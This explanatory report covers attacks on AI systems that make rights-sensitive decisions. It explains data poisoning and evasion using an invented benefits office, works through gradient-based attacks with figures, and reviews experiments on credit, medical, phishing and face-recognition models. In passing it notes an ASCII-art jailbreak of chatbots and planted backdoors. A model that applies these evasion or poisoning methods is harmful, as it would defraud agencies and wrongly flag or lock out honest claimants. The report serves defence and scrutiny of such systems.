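# Attacks on the input and training data of AI systems, and their effects on human rights

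## How an AI system decides about a person, and where its data can be tampered with

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning information into an output, such as a score or a label. A computer program works out the rule from examples, so no programmer has to write it. Welfare offices, banks, police forces and hospitals use such models to help make decisions about people. The examples a model learns from are its *training data*, and the information the finished model turns into an output is its *input data*. Anyone who can alter either can make the model err without changing its code. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

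The stakes are highest when an AI system's output informs a *rights-sensitive decision*, one that affects a person's human rights. For example, a police officer might arrest a man because a face recognition program matched him to a photograph. A welfare agency might stop a family's payment, or an official might refuse an asylum claim after reading a machine-generated summary of the file.

### An invented benefits office

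A hypothetical benefits office uses a model to score each new claim for likely fraud. It sends high-scoring claims to a caseworker and the rest straight to payment.

To build the model, the office collects 10,000 closed cases that its staff investigated in earlier years. Each case consists of three numbers and a label. The first number is the gap, in hundreds of euros a month, between the income the claimant declared and the income in payroll records. The second is the number of times the claimant moved house in the past two years, and the third is the number of missing documents. The label is 1 if the caseworker recorded fraud and 0 if not. It shows what the caseworker concluded, which may differ from what the claimant did.

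During training, a program gives each of the three numbers a weight, scores all 10,000 cases and measures how far the scores lie from the labels. It shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the total error, and repeats this until further shifts no longer help. A case with label 1 pulls the scores of similar cases up, and a case with label 0 pulls them down. Suppose the office ends up with this rule:

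z = −3 + (0.8 × income gap) + (0.5 × moves) + (0.6 × missing documents)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts z, which can be any number, into a score between 0 and 1. The office sets a threshold of 0.6 because its caseworkers can just about keep up with the claims that score higher.

Suppose a woman named Marta applies. She is honest, but her employer's records show €200 a month more than she declared, because they include travel refunds. She has moved once, and one document is missing. So z is −3 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.3, her score is 0.43, and her payment goes out. If her score had been above 0.6, a caseworker would have opened her file, asked for bank statements and perhaps suspended the payment until they arrived.

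The figures above are made up, but governments have built systems that work this way. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that the city built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The model learned from past investigations and computed a risk score from 15 characteristics of each application. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Rotterdam had started earlier, in 2017, with an algorithm that learned from 12,707 past investigations and scored roughly 30,000 recipients. The city paused it in 2021 after an outside audit, according to a report published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in 2026 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was trialling a machine-learning model to select benefit claims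 for review. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) described US states spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-benefit applications before payment.

Officials usually stress that a human makes the final decision, as the DWP does. This is a real safeguard, but it can catch only one kind of error. The caseworker in the invented office sees only the claims above the threshold, so she can correct a wrong flag but will never notice a claim that the system wrongly passed. A wrong flag can also do harm before she corrects it. Amsterdam's investigators could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. In Britain, the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited by IBTimes UK, found that only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error.

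### Where the data can change, and who can change it

An attacker could push Marta over the threshold in two ways. The first is to add €100 to the income in her payroll record. The gap would then be 3 instead of 2, z would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.62. This is an *evasion attack*, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The name comes from spammers and fraudsters who wanted to evade a filter, but the same method can make an honest claim look fraudulent. The second way is to alter the old cases, for instance by marking honest claimants who had moved house as fraudsters. If that raises the weight on moves from 0.5 to 1.3, Marta's claim again scores 0.62, even though its figures are unchanged. This is *data poisoning*, in which the attacker inserts, alters or relabels training data so that the resulting model makes errors.

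Suppose also that the office buys a language model, trained on text from the web, to summarise each file for the caseworker. The path from data to decision then has these openings:

| Point on the path | What an attacker could alter | Who has the access |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Figures in old files, or whole invented cases | An insider; a firm that supplies or stores the files |
| Labels | The recorded finding of fraud or no fraud | A caseworker; a contractor who enters the findings |
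| Web text behind the language model | Web pages, encyclopedia articles | An anonymous contributor; the buyer of a lapsed web domain; a hostile state |
| The new claim | Declared income, scanned documents, a photograph | The applicant; someone who files in the applicant's name |
| Records that the office fetches about the claimant | Payroll and address data | A data supplier; an insider; an intruder on the connection |
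| The score on its way to the caseworker | The number itself, or the threshold | An insider; an intruder in the office's computers |

The last row describes ordinary computer crime. It would work just as well against a spreadsheet, and the usual rules of computer security cover it. The attacks in the other rows exploit the fact that the model learns its behaviour from data.

The evidence that the office should take these people seriously is strongest for applicants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the second half of 2020, people made tens of thousands of attempts to fool the identity checks, including face recognition, that US state agencies used for unemployment claims. An applicant has an obvious motive and needs no special access, because she fills in the form herself.

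Insiders and suppliers have better access to the data and a less obvious motive. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and partner agencies in several countries, tells organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment the data arrive. It adds that third-party material may be wrong by accident or by design, and that the fault can spread from a model trained on it to any model built on that one. The guidance also describes two ways outsiders can tamper with data. Some published training sets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. Developers also train on Wikipedia's scheduled snapshots, and anyone can edit the site shortly before it takes one.

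The threat from hostile states is more speculative. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of European training material on AI and data protection, describes a hypothetical attack by a state on another country's face recognition at the border, either to let its own agents through or to discredit the country that runs it. The second motive would also apply to a benefits office, since a government that suspends thousands of honest claimants loses trust, but this is inference. Vassilev and colleagues list real poisoning cases involving an early chatbot, a spam filter and a service that classifies malicious software, but none involving welfare. They also note that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training.

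### How NIST classifies the attacks

The vocabulary in Vassilev and colleagues' report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has become a common reference. They first separate predictive AI, such as the office's scoring model, from generative AI, such as the language model that writes summaries. Within each, they classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

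The stage of an attack is either training or deployment, when the finished model is in use. Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. A *backdoor* is behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. This attack needs both stages, because the attacker must first corrupt the training data and later place the trigger in a claim.

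Two goals matter here. In an availability attack the attacker wants to stop others from getting timely and reliable use of the system. Someone who scrambles enough labels could make the office's scores so poor that it has to switch the model off, and payments then wait while staff check everything by hand. In an integrity attack the attacker wants a particular wrong output: this claim passes, or that one goes to investigation. Availability poisoning usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, because it damages the model across the board. An integrity attack on a handful of claims may leave those figures almost unchanged, which makes it the more worrying of the two for an individual claimant. (Theft of private data from a model is a different attack, which NIST files under a separate goal, privacy.)

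An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker has access to: the training data, the input data, the model's internal numbers, its source code, or only the ability to submit queries and see the results. For generative systems, NIST adds control over resources, meaning documents or web pages that a language model will read while it works. Some attackers can add training cases but cannot choose the labels. Every applicant to the benefits office is in this position if the office retrains its model each year on recent claims, because the applicant supplies the figures and a caseworker decides whether the case counts as fraud. NIST calls an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning.

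Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design. A fraudster who knows the formula above can calculate, without experimenting, that reducing the income gap by €100 lowers z by 0.8, while one more document lowers it by 0.6. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out how a system performs in the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for example where the attacker knows which characteristics count but not their weights.

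Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks on image classifiers and similar models usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, and that some need only the model's final decision, without a score. A benefits office is harder to attack than those figures suggest, because each query is a claim with a name and address on it, the answer takes weeks, and a claimant may never learn whether the model flagged her.

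An attacker can get round much of this with a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the office's model. He trains it on cases that resemble the office's own, perhaps collected from accomplices who know how their claims went. He knows everything about the stand-in, so he can run a white-box attack on it without the office noticing, and look for the smallest change that brings a claim under the threshold. Then he tries that change on the real office. It often works, because the boundaries between classes tend to overlap in models that learn the same task. How often depends on how vulnerable the target itself is and how complex the surrogate is. In a demonstration, researchers used this method to beat a commercial email filter from the firm Proofpoint.

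Secrecy therefore protects a model less than it seems to. The DWP says that some of its model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. Confidentiality prevents most fraudsters from using a white-box attack, but they can still use a surrogate model. It also keeps honest claimants from learning why the department picked them.

### Tampering, accidental bias and ordinary error

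Suppose the caseworker receives Marta's claim with a score of 0.62. She cannot tell from the score alone what produced it. An intruder may have added €100 to the payroll record, or the payroll firm may have added it by mistake. Someone may have relabelled old cases until the weight on house moves reached 1.3. Or nobody may have tampered with anything, and the weight is 1.3 because earlier caseworkers distrusted people who move often, checked them more closely and recorded fraud more readily.

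A model can go badly wrong without an attacker, as one did in Amsterdam. Its labels came from past investigations, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. Among applicants whose files gave no cause for investigation, the first version of the model flagged 43.88 per cent of non-Dutch people and 25.86 per cent of Dutch people, according to Lighthouse Reports. The city then reweighted the training data to remove the difference, which largely worked on test cases. In a live pilot in the summer of 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The city shelved the pilot that November.

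A system can make wrong decisions about people through ordinary error, even if it uses no learned model. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, matched its Child Benefit records against airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 people. Over 8,000 of those suspended in this first rollout were entitled to the money, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026). Between the pilot and the rollout, HMRC had dropped an early check against payroll tax records.

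A change in the pattern of errors can be a sensible reason to start looking for an attack, but it proves little. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow, gradual change probably means data drift, in which the people or circumstances a model is applied to come to differ from those in its training data, while abrupt and dramatic change more likely means that someone is trying to compromise the model. But HMRC's wrongful suspensions rose abruptly because of a management decision, Amsterdam's bias reversed between one test and the next, and a patient attacker could poison a training set a few records at a time. Inspecting the model may not settle the matter either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

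Most of the useful evidence is outside the model, in the data's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who changed it. If the record shows that someone used a contractor's account to change the label on an old case at two in the morning, the office has grounds to suspect an attack. If the labels are as the caseworkers entered them, and people who move often still get worse results, the fault is in the caseworkers' judgements or in how the office chose whom to investigate.

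Whatever the cause, Marta needs her payment and a corrected file. The European training chapter's definition of integrity fits her position because it covers protection of data against both malicious and accidental alteration, whereas NIST's classification leaves out non-adversarial flaws. But the office has to know the cause before it can protect the next claimant. After an attack, it must restore the altered records, shut off the access, retrain the model and review the decisions made in the meantime. Bias calls for better labels, a different choice of cases or no model at all, while a supplier's mistake may need only a correction and a check that catches the next one. Reweighting the data to correct a suspected bias will leave a poisoner's records in place, and searching for an intruder will not remove caseworkers' prejudices from the labels.

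## Altering the input at the moment of decision

In the invented benefits office, an extra €100 in Marta's payroll record sent her claim to a caseworker. The change worked because her score was already close to the threshold and the income gap has the largest weight. To do this reliably, an attacker has to know which inputs to change, in which direction and by how much. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed, often only slightly, so that a model produces the wrong result. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples on spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

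### How a small change reverses a decision

Suppose a lender describes each applicant with three numbers between 0 and 1. Income counts as 1 at €100,000 a year. Credit use is the share of existing credit limits that the applicant has drawn. Time at the current address counts as 1 at ten years. The lender approves a loan if the following score is 0 or higher:

score = (0.5 × income) − (0.8 × credit use) + (0.3 × time at address)

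Jonas earns €40,000, has drawn 55 per cent of his credit and has lived at his address for four years. His score is 0.20 − 0.44 + 0.12 = −0.12, so the lender refuses him. Assume that the model is right and he would not repay.

The attacker's problem is to find the change that most increases the model's error while moving no single number by more than a limit, ε (epsilon):

maximise J(x + η, y), with every element of η between −ε and +ε

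Here x is the list of input numbers, η the list of changes, y the correct answer and J the measure of error from training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error, while the attacker changes the input to increase it, with the weights fixed. The limit ε stands for how much the attacker can change the input without someone noticing.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to do this, the fast gradient sign method. The gradient is a list with one entry per input, which gives the rate at which the error rises as that input rises. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every input by the full ε in that direction:

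η = ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

For Jonas the error grows as the score grows, so the signs are plus for income, minus for credit use and plus for time at address. With ε at 0.08, the three changes add 0.040, 0.064 and 0.024 to the score. The total is 0.128, or 0.08 × 1.6, where 1.6 is the sum of the weights without their signs. His score is now 0.008 and the lender approves the loan. His file shows an income of €48,000, credit use of 47 per cent and 4.8 years at the address, none of which would look odd to a clerk. An ε of 0.075 would have been enough, since 0.075 × 1.6 is exactly the 0.12 he lacked.

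If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, no other change within the limit moves the score further. A neural network is nonlinear, so the gradient is accurate only near the starting point and the method only approximates the most effective change. Later attacks, such as projected gradient descent and DeepFool, do better. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and bringing the result back within the limit. DeepFool has no fixed limit and looks for the nearest point at which the decision changes.

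### Why more inputs make it easier

By changing each of n inputs by ε, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The lender's model has only three inputs. If it had 300 with the same average weight, the attacker could get the same 0.128 shift by changing each input by 0.0008.

This comparison slightly overstates what an attacker can do, because models with many inputs tend to have smaller weights. But whatever the size of the weights, random errors in the data mostly cancel out, while the attacker's changes all push the score the same way. With 10,000 equally weighted inputs, random errors of size ε typically move the score by about 100 × ε × m, while an attacker can move it by 10,000 × ε × m. A model can therefore work well despite ordinary noise and still fail when someone makes deliberate changes of the same size.

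Early demonstrations used images, which give a model many inputs, at least one per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues started with a simple linear model that misclassified 1.6 per cent of handwritten 3s and 7s, and raised its error rate to 99 per cent with changes that left the digits readable. They also altered a photograph's pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, which changed the label a large network gave it.

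They attributed the weakness of neural networks to their being too linear, but that explanation is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original image and its altered version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more often between them than it does in a random direction. The attack works on networks whatever the reason. The arithmetic above fully explains why it works on a linear score like the lender's.

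### Using the arithmetic against someone else

The attacker need not be the applicant. Ruth earns €60,000, has drawn 45 per cent of her credit and has lived at her address for six years. Her score is 0.30 − 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.12, so she should get her loan. Someone who can edit her records reverses the three signs, so that the file shows €52,000, 53 per cent and 5.2 years. Her score falls by 0.128 to −0.008, and the lender refuses her.

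Ruth is in some ways easier to attack than the lender. Lenders expect applicants to exaggerate, so they check what an applicant declares against a record she cannot edit, such as payroll data. If an intruder or an insider at the data supplier has changed that record, Ruth's honest declaration will look false, and she may never see the record. This is an inference from how such checks work, because experiments usually study dishonest applicants trying to deceive the lender.

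### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

Jonas does not know the weights, but if the lender's website shows him his score, he can work them out with four queries. He enters his real figures first, then raises each input slightly, one at a time. If raising income by 0.01 raises the score by 0.005, the weight on income is 0.5. Attacking a neural network takes many more queries, but score-based attacks also estimate the gradient from small changes in the output.

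Most applicants learn only whether the answer is yes or no. That is still enough for a decision-based attack. Suppose Jonas changes only his income. The website refuses him at €40,000 and approves him at €80,000, so he tries the midpoint, €60,000, and gets a refusal. He then gets approvals at €70,000 and €65,000 and a refusal at €62,500. After six queries he knows that the line lies between €62,500 and €65,000. (It is at €64,000.)

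*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) automates this for records with many fields. Its program makes random changes, mostly to the most influential fields, until the model's answer flips. It then repeatedly halves the distance between the last record with the old answer and the first with the new one, until it finds the boundary. Finally, it reduces the changes to a small set by moving the altered fields back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each step that leaves the answer flipped. The paper reports success rates above 90 per cent across models ranging from standard classifiers to language models.

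That figure comes from a laboratory setting where the model answers every query immediately. The method also needs an estimate of each field's influence, which takes more queries or a stand-in model. A real lender, like the benefits office, would know who sent each query. Some systems also reveal very little to attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers. The first layers exist to block attacks at scale, such as repeated querying. The detector's response combines the layers' results and comes with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change had which effect.

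An attacker who cannot query freely can compute the changes on a surrogate model instead, as researchers did in the medical experiments described below.

### What records and text do not allow

The arithmetic assumes that the attacker can change each input freely, which is nearly true of pixels but often not of fields in an application. Some fields only take whole numbers, so Marta cannot move house 0.08 times. An applicant cannot change his date of birth or his past defaults, because the office gets them from other sources. Some fields also depend on others. If Jonas enters a higher income, his ratio of debt to income must fall to match, or a simple consistency check will detect the change.

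Vassilev and colleagues cite two network security studies which found that attacks designed for images produce impossible records when researchers apply them unchanged. Newer methods account for the limits on valid records when they search for changes to make. These methods give the attacker only a list of numbers, and he still has to produce the payslip or bank statement that would yield them. Kazoom's program keeps every value within its valid range, but an income of €64,000 can fall within that range and still be a false claim that someone could detect by checking tax records.

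Text has its own restrictions. An attacker has to replace whole words or characters, and the result must mean the same to a human reader, since otherwise he has changed the case and not just the model's reading of it. He can try substitutes word by word and keep the one that moves the output most. Sometimes a change of form is enough. In one attack on chatbots, users drew a forbidden word as a picture made of typed characters, and chatbots that blocked the plain word then supplied the harmful information. (Instructions hidden in a document for a language model to obey are a different attack.)

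### An experiment on loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, measured how well the attack works when it cannot change some fields. They used 396,030 loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with private lenders, and trained three kinds of model to distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The attacks could alter only six fields that an applicant might plausibly manipulate: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of revolving credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. Two attacks, fast gradient sign and DeepFool, used full knowledge of the model and were designed to make defaulters look like good borrowers. The fast gradient sign attack could change a number by up to a tenth of its range. A third test corrupted fields at random, setting a tenth of the values to an extreme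 or swapping a category.

The table gives the share of defaulters that each model still caught.

| Test data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 65.0% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepFool | 56.2% | 75.1% | 50.5% |
| Random corruption | 73.7% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

Forty steps of projected gradient descent did exactly as well against logistic regression as the single step of the fast gradient sign method. The theory predicts this for a linear score, and logistic regression is a weighted sum like the lender's score.

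Locking the other fields made the attack much less effective. A common measure of a credit model is the chance that it ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. This chance was about 0.90 on unaltered data. It fell to 0.78 in a tuning run when the fast gradient sign attack could alter every field, but only to 0.86 or 0.87 when the attack could alter just the six unlocked fields.

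The drop in the table is probably larger than a real lender would see, because it assumes that every defaulter manipulates their application with full knowledge of the model. If one in twenty did, logistic regression would lose about half a percentage point instead of eleven. The permitted exaggeration, a tenth of the range, can also be very large. Incomes in the raw data run up to $8.7 million, with a median of $64,000, so the size of the exaggeration depends on how many extreme incomes the researchers removed. Niewzwaag and colleagues call the attacks stylised and note that these omit much of what lenders do to verify an application.

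Random corruption matters more for honest borrowers than the targeted attacks, which did not affect them. It raised the share of good borrowers whom logistic regression classed as defaulters from 16.1 to 19.4 per cent. In a test set of about 62,600 loans, a lender following the model would refuse roughly 1,600 more people who would have repaid. A faulty data feed could do the same harm without an attacker. An attacker who targeted honest borrowers, as in Ruth's case, would probably do considerably more damage per altered field, though the experiment did not test this.

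### Experiments on medical images

A hospital cannot check the pixels of a scan against an outside record. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of skin, to make models that write findings from images report a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They first used a program to outline the part of each image that matters for the diagnosis. They then changed only patches of the background, by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, to draw the model's attention away from the diseased area. They computed the changes on four freely available surrogate models and then tested the images on six others, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

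A language model scored each attack on how far it had altered the diagnostic details while keeping the answer plausible. Attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, scored 0.74, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.48. With a limit of 4 brightness steps, the scores were 0.43 and 0.33. The scores do not measure how often the models misdiagnosed an image. The results do show that changes computed on one set of models carry over to commercial models whose internals the attacker has never seen, though less well to Gemini than to the small open model.

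*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled a chest X-ray as lung opacity with high confidence. After a transferred change to the image, it labelled the same X-ray as COVID-19, again with high confidence, so a doctor could not have used the model's confidence to spot the error. She would still have had the patient in front of her, however, and could have ordered a COVID test. In both experiments the model relied on the image it received, and the attacker needed a way to alter a scan before the model read it. In a hospital, the attacker would have to be an insider or an intruder in the image archive.

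### What attackers did to a commercial phishing detector

All of these attacks came from researchers. The best evidence on what criminals do comes from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Vassilev and colleagues report that Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 of these uncertain cases, or about 2 per cent. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the 100 examples showed signs of the optimisation common in the research literature.

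The 2 per cent does not measure how often attacks occur. The researchers' slides report about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. Most of these looked unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest.

The sample would also miss the most skilled attackers. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains that a commercial detector of this kind blocks a page if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is high, lets the page through if confidence is low, and queues it for an analyst only if confidence is in between. A well-optimised attack would push the confidence low enough that no analyst would see the page. So the original study shows that crude methods work, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues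 found no sign of gradient-based attacks but say that they cannot rule them out. They also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples.

The stronger argument is that a criminal will use the easiest method that works, and blurring a logo takes a minute. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the attack with fewer queries may well have taken more working time. Consistent with this argument, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes from a survey of practitioners that attacks on machine learning are less common than ordinary security incidents. However, *Expanding ML-Documentation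 Standards For Better Security* (2025) warns that they happen significantly more often than many practitioners realise.

Crude alterations can also fool people. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 participants pages that had evaded the detector, without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as fakes, but the best-made ones fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise. Knowing that a claim has been flagged should help the caseworker who reviews it, but she may have no original to compare with a forged payslip.

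This suggests that an office making rights-sensitive decisions should expect forged documents and edited records long before it encounters attackers who compute gradients. Someone who wants Ruth refused and has access to her payroll record can ignore the 0.08 and cut her recorded income by €25,000. Optimisation is worth the effort when a large change would trigger a check, when a radiologist will look at the same image, or when the attacker wants one method that works on thousands of files. A security executive quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that even then the optimisation is cheap, and that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. If he is right, these attacks will become more common as software gets cheaper to write, and evidence from 2022 will understate the risk.

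## Deceiving face recognition, by fraudsters and by people avoiding surveillance

A benefits office that takes claims online can check a claimant's identity by asking her to photograph her identity card and her face, then using a face recognition program to compare the two pictures. Fraudsters try to fool that comparison to collect money in someone else's name. Protesters use closely related methods to stop police cameras from identifying them.

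### How two photographs become a match

A face recognition model converts each photograph into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. In training, the model learns to give similar lists to photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists to photographs of different people. A real list usually has hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the method. Suppose the invented benefits office adds a face check, and its model produces these lists for Marta and for Viktor, who wants to claim in her name:

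| Photograph | List |
|---|---|
| Marta's identity card | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| Marta's selfie | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| Viktor's face | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The usual measure of how alike two lists are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. All three lists above have length 1, so only the top line matters. Marta's selfie and card score 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, while Viktor's face and Marta's card score 0.36. The office sets a threshold of 0.7, so it accepts Marta and rejects Viktor.

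Police who want to identify a stranger in a crowd have a harder task, because they compare one face with every photograph in a database. If the system wrongly matches 1 in 100 pairs of different people, a search through 10,000 photographs of other people will produce about 100 false matches. Large searches therefore need a stricter threshold, which misses more genuine matches.

### Dodging and impersonation

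An attacker can use the methods of the previous section to lower the similarity to his own photograph (dodging) or raise the similarity to someone else's (impersonation).

Suppose Viktor holds a printed pattern against his cheek and his list becomes (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). His similarity to Marta's card rises to 0.80, and the office accepts him as Marta. But his similarity to his own earlier photograph is still 0.77, so a police search would still find him. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026) reports the same effect from patches pasted onto image files. On the FaceNet model, the average similarity to the target rose from 18 to 48 per cent, while the similarity to the real person fell only from 75 to 69 per cent.

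Now suppose Marta paints her face before a demonstration and her list becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8). Her similarity to her own card is 0.48, so the police do not find her. Her similarity to Viktor is 0.64. If the police lower the threshold to 0.6 to catch more people in disguise, they will still miss Marta and will match her painted face to Viktor, who was at home.

Both attacks can therefore harm someone who took no part in them. Viktor becomes a suspect because of Marta's paint, and false matches of this kind have led to wrongful arrests. Marta loses her identity to Viktor's pattern. He collects her money, and when she applies herself, the office may find that an account in her name already exists and block her as the impostor. An insider could also lock her out by altering the photograph on file, since her real face would then fail every check. (The last two examples are inferences from how such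 checks work.)

Adjusting the threshold cannot stop both attacks. Raising it to 0.85 would defeat Viktor's pattern but make dodging easier. It would also reject Marta herself if a dim photograph from an old phone scored 0.82.

### Glasses, phone screens and reflections

A pattern that someone wears has to work whatever the camera angle and lighting. Attackers therefore test candidate patterns on many simulated versions of the scene and keep the pattern that works best on average. Vassilev and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation.

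In the best-known early demonstration, in 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on spectacle frames. Claudel and colleagues report that the glasses had success rates of up to 97 per cent for dodging recognition and 75 per cent for impersonating someone else. In their own comparison of impersonation attacks ten years later, the glasses succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time and their own patch 26.7 per cent. Success depends heavily on the model, the threshold and the photographs, so the rate from one test is a poor guide to the rate on another system.

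Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, showed the pattern on a phone instead of printing it. They used three open models as surrogates to compute a pattern designed to make a volunteer's face as dissimilar as possible from the same face without it. The volunteer then held the phone near the mouth in front of a commercial face recognition camera whose internals the researchers did not know. For each method, five volunteers each tried five personal patterns five times, for a total of 125 trials. Two versions of the new method made the camera report the wrong identity in 56 and 48 per cent of trials. Three older methods, shown on the same phone, did so in 24 to 28 per cent. A black, white or randomly patterned screen did not have this effect.

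Because the camera is sold commercially, this test is better evidence about deployed systems than a test on open models. But five people are too few to estimate how often the attack would work on the public, and the researchers did not try to impersonate anyone. The advantage was much smaller on Face++, a commercial online service, where the average similarity was 0.755 with the better version of the attack and 0.784 with the best older method. The attack suits unattended cameras, because a guard would notice a visitor holding a lit phone in front of his mouth.

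Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted a nineteenth-century stage illusion. They placed a sheet of glass at 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker's face, and laid a tablet showing the target's face on the table below. The glass reflects the tablet into the camera, which records a blend:

recorded image = (1 − R) × attacker's face + R × target's face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9 per cent in this set-up. If the two faces are equally bright, the target's face makes up 9 per cent of the picture. If the tablet is ten times brighter than the attacker's face, the two faces contribute almost equally (0.90 against 0.91). The attacker can adjust the blend by changing the brightness.

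They tested 100 identities on five open-source matching models, but not on any deployed system. The table shows the share of video frames that matched each person, at a threshold at which the models wrongly match 5 per cent of pairs of different people.

| Matching model | Attacker | Intended target | Uninvolved third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 37.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| AdaFace | 59.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
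| buffalo_l | 61.9% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| VGG-Face | 55.6% | 6.1% | 20.4% |
| ArcFace | 57.0% | 6.7% | 25.3% |

The attack worked poorly as impersonation, since the attacker usually still matched himself and rarely matched the target. The last column is more troubling because, on two models, the attacker matched a person whose picture was nowhere in the scene in a fifth to a quarter of frames. The loose threshold probably accounts for some of these matches, since ArcFace's figure falls to 13.5 per cent at a threshold that accepts 1 per cent of wrong pairs. But a system that examines many frames and acts on any match would do worse than these averages. Even at the stricter threshold, ArcFace accepted a wrong identity at least once in 81 of the 100 videos.

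Fitzsimmons and Czajka also claim that the reflection gets past spoof detectors, which are programs meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph, mask or screen. The evidence for this is weak, because they used no live people and showed the attacker's face on a laptop. A good detector should have rejected those images even without a reflection, but the three detectors passed 90 to 95 per cent of them as live. With a strong reflection, they passed 80 to 96 per cent, and two of the three passed fewer images than before. The experiment doesn't show how a detector that can recognise a laptop screen would handle a reflection in front of a living person.

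### The attacks on ID.me

Criminals have used simpler tools to attack a deployed system on a large scale. ID.me is an American company that checks identities for state unemployment agencies. Lincoln Daily News' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost* describes how the company compares a claimant's selfie with the photograph on an identity document, offers a video call if that fails, and keeps the selfies to compare with later ones.

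The fraud attempts of late 2020 mentioned earlier targeted ID.me, which found more than 80,000 of them, according to Vassilev and colleagues. People wore masks, showed pictures or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes, which are computer-generated imitations of a real person. They wanted to claim government unemployment benefits during the COVID pandemic.

The figure of 80,000 covers only attempts that the company detected, so it does not show how many others succeeded. Blake Hall, ID.me's chief executive, said in ClickOrlando's *Cyber thieves using 3D masks to deceive unemployment video security* (2021) that masks appeared in roughly 2 per cent of new applications. His company sells the remedy, which is a reason to be cautious about its numbers. According to Vice's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems*, his public estimates of national losses from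 unemployment fraud rose from $100 billion to $400 billion within months. Hall disputed the first figure and said that his estimates grew as the company screened claimants in more states.

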